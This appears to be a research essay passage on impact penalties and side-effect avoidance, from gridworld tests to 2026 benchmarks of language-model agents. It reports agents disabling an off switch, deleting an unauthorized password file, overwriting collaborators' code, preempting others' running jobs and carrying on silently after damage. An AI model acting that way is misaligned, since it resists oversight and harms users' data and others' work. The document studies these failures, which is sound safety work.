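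No penalty with the starting-state or inaction baseline passed all four tests. Of these penalties, only one-sided relative reachability with the inaction baseline and γᵣ = 1 passed the first three, but it failed the fourth because it led the agent to disable its off switch. This failure depends on how the simulation represents a shutdown. It did not appear in another test world, where an interrupted agent gets stuck but the episode continues.

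With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both passed every test that Krakovna and colleagues gave them. Turner and colleagues got similar results when they ran such a comparison for their own method, except for the starting-state baseline in the off-switch world. These early experiments favor the stepwise baseline, but none of them includes a case like the open front door, which is the basis of the main argument against it. Krakovna and colleagues worked through that example on paper when they recommended the inaction baseline in 2020.

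The test conditions also favored the penalties. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of the weight β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that scored best on a measure of true performance that the agent could not see. A designer who had such a measure would have little need for an impact penalty. The failures are therefore more convincing than the successes, because a score of 0 means that none of the eight weights avoided the fault. The program also had a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing, and it tracked how reachable each state was from every other, which is impractical in anything much larger than these maps.

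### Worlds that need a change

An agent can pass most of these tests by disturbing as little as possible. Shah and colleagues (2019) included worlds where that isn't enough. They compared their own method, which infers people's preferences from the present state, with three others: a penalty on changes to listed features, relative reachability measured against an inaction baseline, and following the task reward alone.

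| Does the robot behave as its owner would want? | Vase in the way | Toy train | Apple picking | Batteries, easy | Batteries, hard | Far-away vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Penalty on changed features | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Inferred preferences | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

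The two penalties gave different results only for the toy train, the one breakable thing that moved on its own. The robot with the feature penalty broke the train immediately to stop it from moving. The robot with the reachability penalty left it running, because the train would also have run if the robot had done nothing, and breaking it was irreversible.

In the easy battery world, the task reward includes keeping the train running. Both penalties count using a battery as a side effect, so the robots with these penalties replaced the train's battery only when the penalty weight was small. In the hard version, the task reward covers only reaching a door, and neither robot replaced the battery at any weight. Switching from a preservation design to an own-impact penalty made no difference because neither gives a robot a reason to help with something outside its task.

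The robot that inferred preferences did replace the battery, but it broke the far-away vase. Both penalized robots avoided that vase, because a penalty does not depend on evidence of what the owner wants.

Shah and colleagues built these worlds to show particular strengths and weaknesses of their method, so five passes out of six shouldn't be read as a general success rate. They also tested the method with wrong estimates of how long the owner, Alice, had been acting. When the estimate was too long, the robot still learned what to avoid but was worse at learning what to do. For example, if Alice had supposedly been acting for 100 steps, finding only two apples in the basket would suggest that she barely wanted any. At worst, the robot did about as well as one that followed the task reward alone.

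### Interference at a cost, and larger worlds

In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tested their bonus for keeping future tasks possible, with and without the imaginary reference agent that follows the inaction baseline. They compared it with a bonus for staying able to return to the starting state. One test used a harder version of the Sushi world, in which the route that removes the dish is longer than the route that leaves it. In two additional worlds, the agent collects two or three coins and may trap boxes against the walls to reach the coins faster.

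Some agents used a future-task bonus that was calculated exactly. Others used a neural network's estimate of it, since the exact method ran out of memory in the world with three coins. The numbers are average faults per episode, over 10 training runs for the exact agents and 50 for the ones with a network.

| Bonus added to the task reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
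|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the starting state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Without a baseline, the exact agent took the longer route and removed the sushi in every episode, giving up some of its reward to interfere. The researchers had set the weight as high as they could without stopping the agent from completing its task, so they were testing the incentive near its strongest. This rule is more realistic than the one in the 2018 experiments because a designer can apply it without knowing the true score.

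Adding the baseline cut the network agent's interference from 0.64 to 0.05. It left the other four results unchanged, which was expected because the agent is the only source of change in those worlds.

The network agents were less reliable than the exact ones. With three coins, they still trapped about one box per episode, while an agent with no bonus trapped three. The method uses the inaction baseline, but none of these worlds tests for offsetting. The Vase world here has a vase on the shortest path but no conveyor belt.

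Also in 2020, Alexander Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a collection of large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die according to fixed rules. They used a single randomly generated auxiliary goal. Their agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, which suggests that the method does not need tiny maps or many auxiliary goals.

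### What counts as a side effect for a language-model agent

A language-model agent usually works from a written request, so researchers can define side effects as changes the user didn't authorize. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, it lists the changes the user's request permits and counts any other successful change as collateral damage. For example, if the user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, also commenting on the internal ticket about the outage counts as collateral damage, even if the comment is helpful.

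Each of 11 models attempted every task. The agents made an unauthorized change in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Rates for individual models ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%. Gemini 3 Flash, which achieved the goal most often (95.5%), made unauthorized changes in 12.4% of its runs.

Much of this comes from requests that were deliberately ambiguous, such as an instruction to forward Alice's email when she had sent two with the same subject. The agent was supposed to ask which one, so any change it made before asking counted against it. This happened in 38.8% of those runs. These tasks have no goal to check, so the researchers count the goal as achieved by default. Without the ambiguous tasks, the share of successful runs with an unauthorized change falls from 12.8% to 4.1%. The lower figure is a better estimate of how often an agent does a clear job correctly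 and then does something extra.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition for programming tasks. An action is overeager if the request did not authorize it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads sensitive data. In one case, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old file that holds the only copy of some passwords. Three of the four agent products they tested deleted the password file.

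The researchers also found that the rate of overeager actions depends heavily on whether the request states what is in scope. On matched tasks, Claude Code took no such actions when the request included that statement, and took them in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed it. For every model they tested in more than one product, removing the statement raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points. Stating the scope therefore works well, but designers wanted impact penalties for cases where nobody has stated it.

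The software around the model had an even larger effect. Products that let the agent proceed by default had rates between 5.4% and 27.7%, while one that stops to ask had rates between 0.2% and 4.5%. For a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. Qu and colleagues included only tasks on which a careless agent would do more damage than a careful one, so the rates can be used to compare agents but don't show how often ordinary requests go wrong.

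Other researchers look at the state of the files afterward. *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 150 programming tasks with two automatic checks, one for whether the agent completed the task and one for a particular kind of damage. In one task, the agent has to append one file to another in a way that is safe to repeat. An agent can do this by emptying the first file afterward, which nobody asked for. Four leading models completed 95.1% of the tasks on average, but in 58.2% of all runs they completed the task and caused the damage, and in only 37.0% did they complete it safely. The benchmark includes only tasks on which a weaker model had already caused the damage, so these are not base rates either. Human reviewers judged 84% of a sample of 25 tasks to be valid tests.

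The same run can count under one definition and not the other. An unauthorized comment on a ticket counts under the first even if it does no harm, while the second covers only damage that the researchers wrote a test to detect. *SABER* (2026), another set of programming tasks, combines a record of the agent's actions with the resulting state of the project. In all of these studies, someone has to specify for each task what is permitted or what is harmful.

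If a log shows that an agent deleted a file, nobody needs to predict what would have happened without the agent, a problem that occupied the designers of impact penalties. But the log covers only the agent's direct changes. If the agent sends an email and a colleague cancels a meeting because of it, the log doesn't attribute the cancellation to the agent.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied damage outside the laboratory by collecting 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of these, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the reports gave enough detail, 40% of the losses could not be fully recovered, and in 68% of cases the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. People choose which incidents to publish, so these figures describe the reports and not agents in general.

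Zhong and colleagues then built a file system that holds an agent's changes for review and shows the agent which files each command has changed. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly does damage. Without the system, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in the other. With it, the agent noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the remaining 3, it saw the changes but took them for part of the job. One script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, which the agent considered normal for that kind of task. Designers of impact penalties face the same difficulty when they try to separate the effects a task requires from the rest. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes were easier to notice than they would be in ordinary work.

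### When other people are changing things too

In most of these tests, only the agent acts. *Task Success Is Not Enough* computes the final state by applying the agent's changes to the starting state, so every change comes from the agent. The test therefore can't distinguish an agent that avoids causing side effects itself from one that resists change by anyone. SABER's test environments also don't fully reproduce systems with several users.

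In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) analyzed a collection of real programming sessions and found that the user also changed the code in 59.0% of them. Several studies from 2026 put agents in this situation.

In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) start an agent on a programming task, save everything at some point, and run two continuations from there. They change something relevant in only one of them, such as the code, the available tools or the user's goal. To succeed, the agent must complete the current task and preserve whatever work is still valid, including other people's. Because both continuations start from the same point, the researchers can tell whether an agent failed because of the change or would have failed without it.

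All 17 systems did worse when something changed. GPT-6 Astra, the best system, succeeded in 67.35% of the undisturbed continuations and 24.79% of the disturbed ones. Changes made by people were not the main cause of the drop. When a user had edited the code, Kimi-K3 succeeded in both continuations, or finished before the edit, in 63.5% of cases. No system did either when the agent's tools or access rights changed.

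In one case, a collaborator added a new function to the project while the agent was working. The agent first used the function, then removed it while fixing the original problem. All 39 original tests still passed, and only the additional check for preserved work detected the loss. The agent had no penalty based on a starting-state baseline, yet it returned part of the code to how it was before the collaborator arrived, as an agent with that penalty might. The final state alone therefore doesn't show why an agent has undone someone's work.

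One possible reason is that agents rely on outdated information about the project. Huang and colleagues told five of the systems about the change, showed them the current state of the project and removed the earlier conversation. This raised the rate of paired success by 6 to 9 percentage points, though it stayed below 18%. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) suggests another reason. It examines agents that take turns on the same code and defines an overwrite as a turn in which an agent removes at least half the lines its predecessor just added. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistake a predecessor's edits that serve a separate purpose for a failed attempt at their own task.

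But leaving other people's changes alone is sometimes wrong. Tan and colleagues had a simulated user make plausible but wrong edits to the code that the agent was repairing. Nine models solved a smaller share of tasks than when they worked alone, by 7.7 percentage points on average and between 1.3 and 16.5 points for individual models. In 63.3% of the failed runs, the user's faulty code remained at the end. An agent that never touched anyone else's edits would have kept the collaborator's function in Huang and colleagues' test but failed this one. A penalty with the stepwise baseline would discourage the agent from removing the edits in both tests, so the agent would have to learn from its task when removing them is worth the penalty.

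Agents can also disrupt work that is already running. In *ClashBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) define *destructive resource preemption* as stopping, overwriting or degrading an existing job to obtain resources for a new task. They built 268 such conflicts, covering 55 types of resource, and tested 17 models on them. The agent in the Sushi world removed the dish to lower a penalty, while these agents disrupt other work because it is using resources they need for their own task. An own-impact penalty would discourage the disruption, since the job would have kept running if the agent had done nothing.

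Researchers now test agents in worlds that other people are changing, but none of these studies gives the agent an impact penalty or compares baselines. The nearest equivalent of the Sushi test would be a project in which a colleague deliberately deletes something unrelated to the agent's task. Researchers could then use Huang and colleagues' method of continuing twice from the same point to see whether the agent puts it back, and whether it does so more often with a starting-state baseline than with an inaction baseline.

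## Does the objection still reach penalties on the agent's own changes?

How much of the objection still applies depends on which of the four charges a critic makes. In the Sushi tests, agents with an inaction baseline let the person eat, so critics can't accuse them of stopping other people from changing things. But an own-impact penalty can still discourage an agent from planting trees that everyone wants, and it can leave an agent with no reason to prevent a crash.

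### Resisting other people

In a 2021 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna, lead author of the 2018 and 2020 papers on baselines, said the aim is for an agent with no task to do nothing, "as opposed to going around taking sushi away from humans". In the town, the residents may fell 30 trees, plant 20 or dam the river. Any of these changes would also happen in the default trajectory, so the residents stay as free to change their town as before.

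The critic has a better case when people act because of something the agent did, as with the saws, and the case gets stronger as people's lives come to depend on the agent. If the agent does only separate, limited jobs, few of the residents' choices depend on it and the objection is weak. But if it plans the town's budget, designs its houses and answers its letters, nearly everything the residents do differs from what they would have done without it, so very little cancels out. An agent with the inaction baseline would then have a reason to steer people back toward a course of events that they left years ago. The stepwise baseline removes that reason because it accepts past reactions as given. With rollouts, though, the agent still does best to choose actions that people will hardly react to.

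### Good effects that nobody requested

The charge of resisting improvement does apply to a two-sided penalty. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and earns a reward for production. Its designer penalizes the mass of waste it releases, compared with a plant that isn't running. Suppose two reactions produce the same amount, but one releases 10 tons of oxygen per batch and the other releases 4 tons of poison. If the penalty has weight β, the agent chooses the poisonous reaction, because its penalty is 4β instead of 10β. Changing β doesn't help. The poisonous reaction scores better at every weight low enough for the plant to run, and at higher weights the plant stands idle.

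In another version of the example, the agent discovers a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost while it does its other work. Lindner and colleagues think the agent should do so, but the penalty discourages this. They concede that very good surprises may be unlikely but argue that designers should still account for them.

Defenders reply that people can include any improvement they choose in the task reward, so the plant's owners can make carbon capture part of the task. Krakovna told AXRP that the reward function specifies what the agent should do and the impact measure specifies what it should not do.

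Her interviewer, Daniel Filan, pressed her on inventions such as a cure for cancer or the internet. People want such things mainly for what they can do with them afterward, and no designer could write all of that into a reward. The agent might therefore build something that technically meets the request but nobody can use. Krakovna agreed that the good consequences of a task are hard to specify and to separate from side effects, and she had no solution that satisfied her. So the defense works well for an improvement with a definite result, such as 10 new trees in an empty plot, but poorly for a tool whose benefits come from uses nobody has thought of yet.

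Another option, suggested by Lindner and colleagues, is to treat a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback, instead of simply subtracting it from the reward. An agent that discovered the carbon method would then describe it and wait for an answer. The improvement would be delayed rather than lost, provided that somebody has time to read the requests and can judge them.

A small loss per task could still add up if AI agents did much of the world's work. Suppose a fifth of the welcome changes in the town are unplanned by-products of other work, and the penalty suppresses every by-product of the agents' work. The town then loses 2% of its welcome changes if agents do 10% of the work, and 18% if they do 90%. The penalty also prevents harmful by-products, so it does harm overall only if the suppressed effects would have been good on balance. Amodei and colleagues expected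 them to be bad on average. That seems a reasonable guess for a robot in a furnished room, but it is less obviously right for agents that do research or run factories. The slowdown also depends on how many developers adopt the penalty, since agents without one would go on changing the world at full speed. Alexander Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation, expects competition to push developers to cut corners on safety measures, especially costly ones.

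### Can a penalty ignore values and still be useful?

A designer could exempt welcome effects if there were a way to recognize them without knowing what people value. Rohin Shah doubts that there is. He argues that it is hard for an impact measure to be *objective*, *safe* and *useful* at once. An objective measure doesn't depend on human values, a safe one rules out every catastrophic plan, and a useful one still lets the agent do what people want from it. Any two of these seem possible without the third. A ban on all action is objective and safe, no penalty at all is objective and useful, and a penalty based on a good model of human values might be safe and useful.

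His example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. If people had cared enormously about human superiority at games, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, even with exactly the same program, boards and moves. A measure based only on events must therefore treat AlphaGo the same way whether or not people care this much. It would either allow a disaster for people who do or forbid a program that is harmless to everybody else.

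Shah has not proved that the three are incompatible. He treats the argument as a challenge that any proposed measure should answer. Turner replied that researchers had already solved several impact-measure problems that once looked impossible, and that failing to see a solution does not show there is none.

Krakovna told AXRP that she largely agrees with Shah. In an example she mentioned from Stuart Armstrong, an agent crossing a room knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Somebody may mind a great deal if the water is special, but nobody minds if it is ordinary, so the agent has to know something about people's preferences to tell whether the spill matters. She suggested including such preferences in the features used to describe the world, or in the weights on the options that the agent should keep open.

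If the designer has to teach the agent about human preferences anyway, the penalty may seem unnecessary. Krakovna was unsure about this, but she thought a separate low-impact term might make the reward easier for people to inspect. She described the research as "minimalistic value alignment", meaning that the agent may not do exactly what people want but should at least avoid disasters such as turning everything into paperclips.

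Turner answers the problem by distinguishing between preventing the agent from gaining power and avoiding side effects in general. He thinks that a clean solution to the first, if one exists, will not require knowing what particular things mean to people. Power helps with nearly any goal, so even a penalty based on random goals can detect a large gain in power. Avoiding every bad side effect does require such knowledge, because the agent has to know, for example, how people value a cat compared with a pigeon. It also has to notice effects that don't change its own options. If it causes a vase to break on the other side of the planet, its ability to pursue its own goals hardly changes, so attainable utility preservation would miss the damage.

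This separation narrows the objection, because a designer who only wants to stop an agent from taking over the town has no reason to discourage it from planting trees. However, the two-sided formula doesn't separate the two aims, because it also penalizes small, harmless gains in ability, such as finding a better route to the tool shed. A designer who cares only about power would have to allow small gains and penalize only large ones.

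*Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* argues that some critics fault impact penalties for not doing things nobody intended them to do, since the penalties were never meant as a complete solution to alignment. Lindner and colleagues report an interpretation from Turner and colleagues that supports this defense, in which the penalty weight can express how badly the designer thinks the task reward might be misspecified. On this reading, a high weight means only that the designer distrusts the reward formula.

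That is a good defense of a penalty on a delivery robot, whose owner can switch it off and plant the trees. It is much weaker for a system that makes most of the decisions in a town for decades. If nobody else can make the changes that the penalty discourages, the designer's intention to use the penalty only as a precaution makes little practical difference.

### A future without the agent is not the present

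A design overrates the present if it scores the existing state above a better one. An own-impact penalty has no term for the existing state, and the default trajectory can move far from it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, November 2026) gives definitions that make the difference measurable.

Their *baseline value* is the expected value, by the designer's real preferences, of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. Their *orthogonal value* is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with those preferences. Formally, they draw this course of events at random, independently of the preferences, from the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one with the shortest computer program. For any number η between 0 and 1, an agent's performance V is *η-catastrophic* if

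V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

When η = 0, this covers any performance no better than having no agent, but when η = 1, it covers only performance as bad as if the benefits of human effort had disappeared.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks. A player has spent a long time building a city and is still improving it. A very short program can fill the world with random blocks or with nothing but air, and either would almost certainly leave no city. That is about as bad as if an agent had used the city for raw materials while pursuing some unrelated goal. A malicious agent could do worse by building a city of giant spiders if it knew the player was terrified of them.

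In the grid example, the orthogonal value is 0, and people's continued improvements contribute 3.7 of the baseline value of about 7.8. An agent that froze the world as it was would lose those 3.7 points. That is nearly half the gap between the baseline and orthogonal values, so the agent's performance would be η-catastrophic for every η up to about 0.47. An agent that did nothing and let people continue their improvements would lose none of that value.

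The critic can reply that the default trajectory is also a favored course of events, and that it may be a bad one. Suppose a river will flood 20 houses tonight unless somebody shuts a gate, and only the agent has noticed. A two-sided measure that counts flooded houses adds 20β to the agent's penalty if it shuts the gate and nothing if it doesn't. A one-sided measure adds no penalty for shutting the gate, but it also gives the agent no reason to shut it.

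Krakovna answers that the baseline marks what happens by default, not what should happen. Specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each environment, which designers of impact measures generally try to avoid. So a designer can use this baseline without believing that floods are good. But an agent with no other reward and a two-sided penalty will still leave the gate open, just as if it preferred the flood.

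Marklund and colleagues make much the same comparison but don't get this result, because they measure value instead of distance. By their definitions, an agent that raises the value of the future from 7.8 to 10 has done well. But they assume the designer has real preferences to measure by, and an impact penalty is supposed to work when nobody has managed to write those preferences down.

They also acknowledge that the baseline value can fall below the orthogonal value, for instance if the world starts near the state people most want to avoid and human activity makes it worse. Their scale then loses its meaning. They call such cases contrived, which is plausible for the world as a whole, but a bad default is quite ordinary for a single river on a single night.

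### Status quo bias or omission bias?

Much of what remains of the objection concerns an agent that stands by, which sounds more like omission bias than status quo bias. Psychologists tell the two apart by using choices in which keeping the existing state requires action, and this method works for agents too. The table shows what an agent with no task reward would do in four situations, assuming two-sided measures that count trees or intact cars.

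| Situation | Favors the existing state | Favors inaction | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents are about to fell 30 trees | Stops them | Lets them | Lets them | Lets them |
| The agent could plant 10 trees that everyone wants | Doesn't plant | Doesn't plant | Doesn't plant | Doesn't plant |
| The agent has just taken over a moving car, which will crash unless it steers | Steers | Lets it crash | Lets it crash | Lets it crash |
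| The agent earlier saved 10 trees from disease | Leaves them | Leaves them | Leaves them | Fells 10 trees |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent behaves in every row like one that favors inaction. With the inaction baseline, it does so in every row except the last, where it offsets its own work. Offsetting reflects neither status quo bias nor omission bias, because the agent acts to change the existing state.

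Omission bias is also narrower than a general preference for inaction, because it concerns harm. A two-sided penalty goes further than the bias seen in the psychology experiments, since it also discourages good actions that harm nobody, such as planting welcome trees. A one-sided penalty on lost trees doesn't discourage planting, so it resembles omission bias more closely.

Favoring inaction is a bias only if nothing justifies it. Some philosophers would justify it by a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it, but a designer can defend the penalty without settling that question. Suppose an agent that steps in unasked does 1 unit of good when it is right, which is 90% of the time, and 20 units of harm when it is wrong. On average, it does 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 units of good, so the designer should discourage it from stepping in. If it were right 96% of the time, the average would be 0.96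 − 0.8 = 0.16, and the same discouragement would do more harm than good. The break-even point is about 95%.

The case for favoring inaction therefore depends on facts about the agent that can change. A designer who keeps the weight fixed while the agent's judgment improves will eventually need another justification. One candidate is that people should make certain decisions themselves even when an agent would decide better. That is a view about who should have authority, so evidence of the agent's accuracy can't establish it.

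### Does the starting date still matter?

The residents felled their 30 trees in March, so the starting-state baseline gave an agent that started in February a different target from one that started in April. An own-impact penalty avoids this problem because the February agent's default trajectory already includes the felling. Both agents therefore compare the town with one that has 70 trees.

The date used for the baseline can still matter when agents have already changed the world. Marklund and colleagues measure baseline value from the moment the agent becomes available. Suppose one agent raises the value of the town's future from 8 to 10, and a year later the designer considers deploying another. The second agent's baseline is now about 10, so returning the value to 8 would count as detrimental. If the baseline were set before the first agent, the same result would count as no change.

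This date isn't arbitrary, because it is when somebody decides whether to deploy the second agent, and the comparison shows what difference that decision makes. An inaction baseline that restarts whenever the software happens to update is harder to justify. The stepwise baseline has no fixed date, so the objection that the date is arbitrary doesn't apply to it.

### The line in OpenAI's guidance

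OpenAI's written guidance for its models favors inaction more clearly than it favors keeping the world as it is. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells the assistant to minimize "the chance of additional external impacts", which covers good effects as well as bad ones. OpenAI separately tells the assistant to avoid bad surprises, which it defines as "unexpected, durable negative outcomes" that the user might not have intended.

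The same version restricts unrequested improvements. The assistant may consider OpenAI's goal of benefiting humanity when interpreting the rules, but it should "never take actions to directly try to benefit humanity unless explicitly instructed". If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the assistant can suggest what to say but must not message the colleague on its own initiative. When two of the highest-ranking principles conflict, the assistant should "default to inaction".

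None of this protects the world as it is. Users can ask for large changes, within limits set by other rules, and the assistant must not pursue the goal of "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality". An assistant working for the town would have no mandate to stop residents from cutting down their trees. If going beyond the agreed task would produce much better results, the assistant should tell the user and ask for approval. Lindner and colleagues would handle a high penalty the same way. This also suits the flood case, because an agent that isn't allowed to shut the gate can still warn someone who is.

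OpenAI now expects its models to use more judgment. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, calls for agents to fill in missing details themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". OpenAI replaced the 2025 version of the Model Spec in October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says OpenAI wants models to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

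The new version of the Model Spec is organized around five values. One is harm minimization, which includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A model that followed this second value would have a reason not to restrain the residents, whereas an own-impact penalty at best removes the incentive to restrain them. Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.
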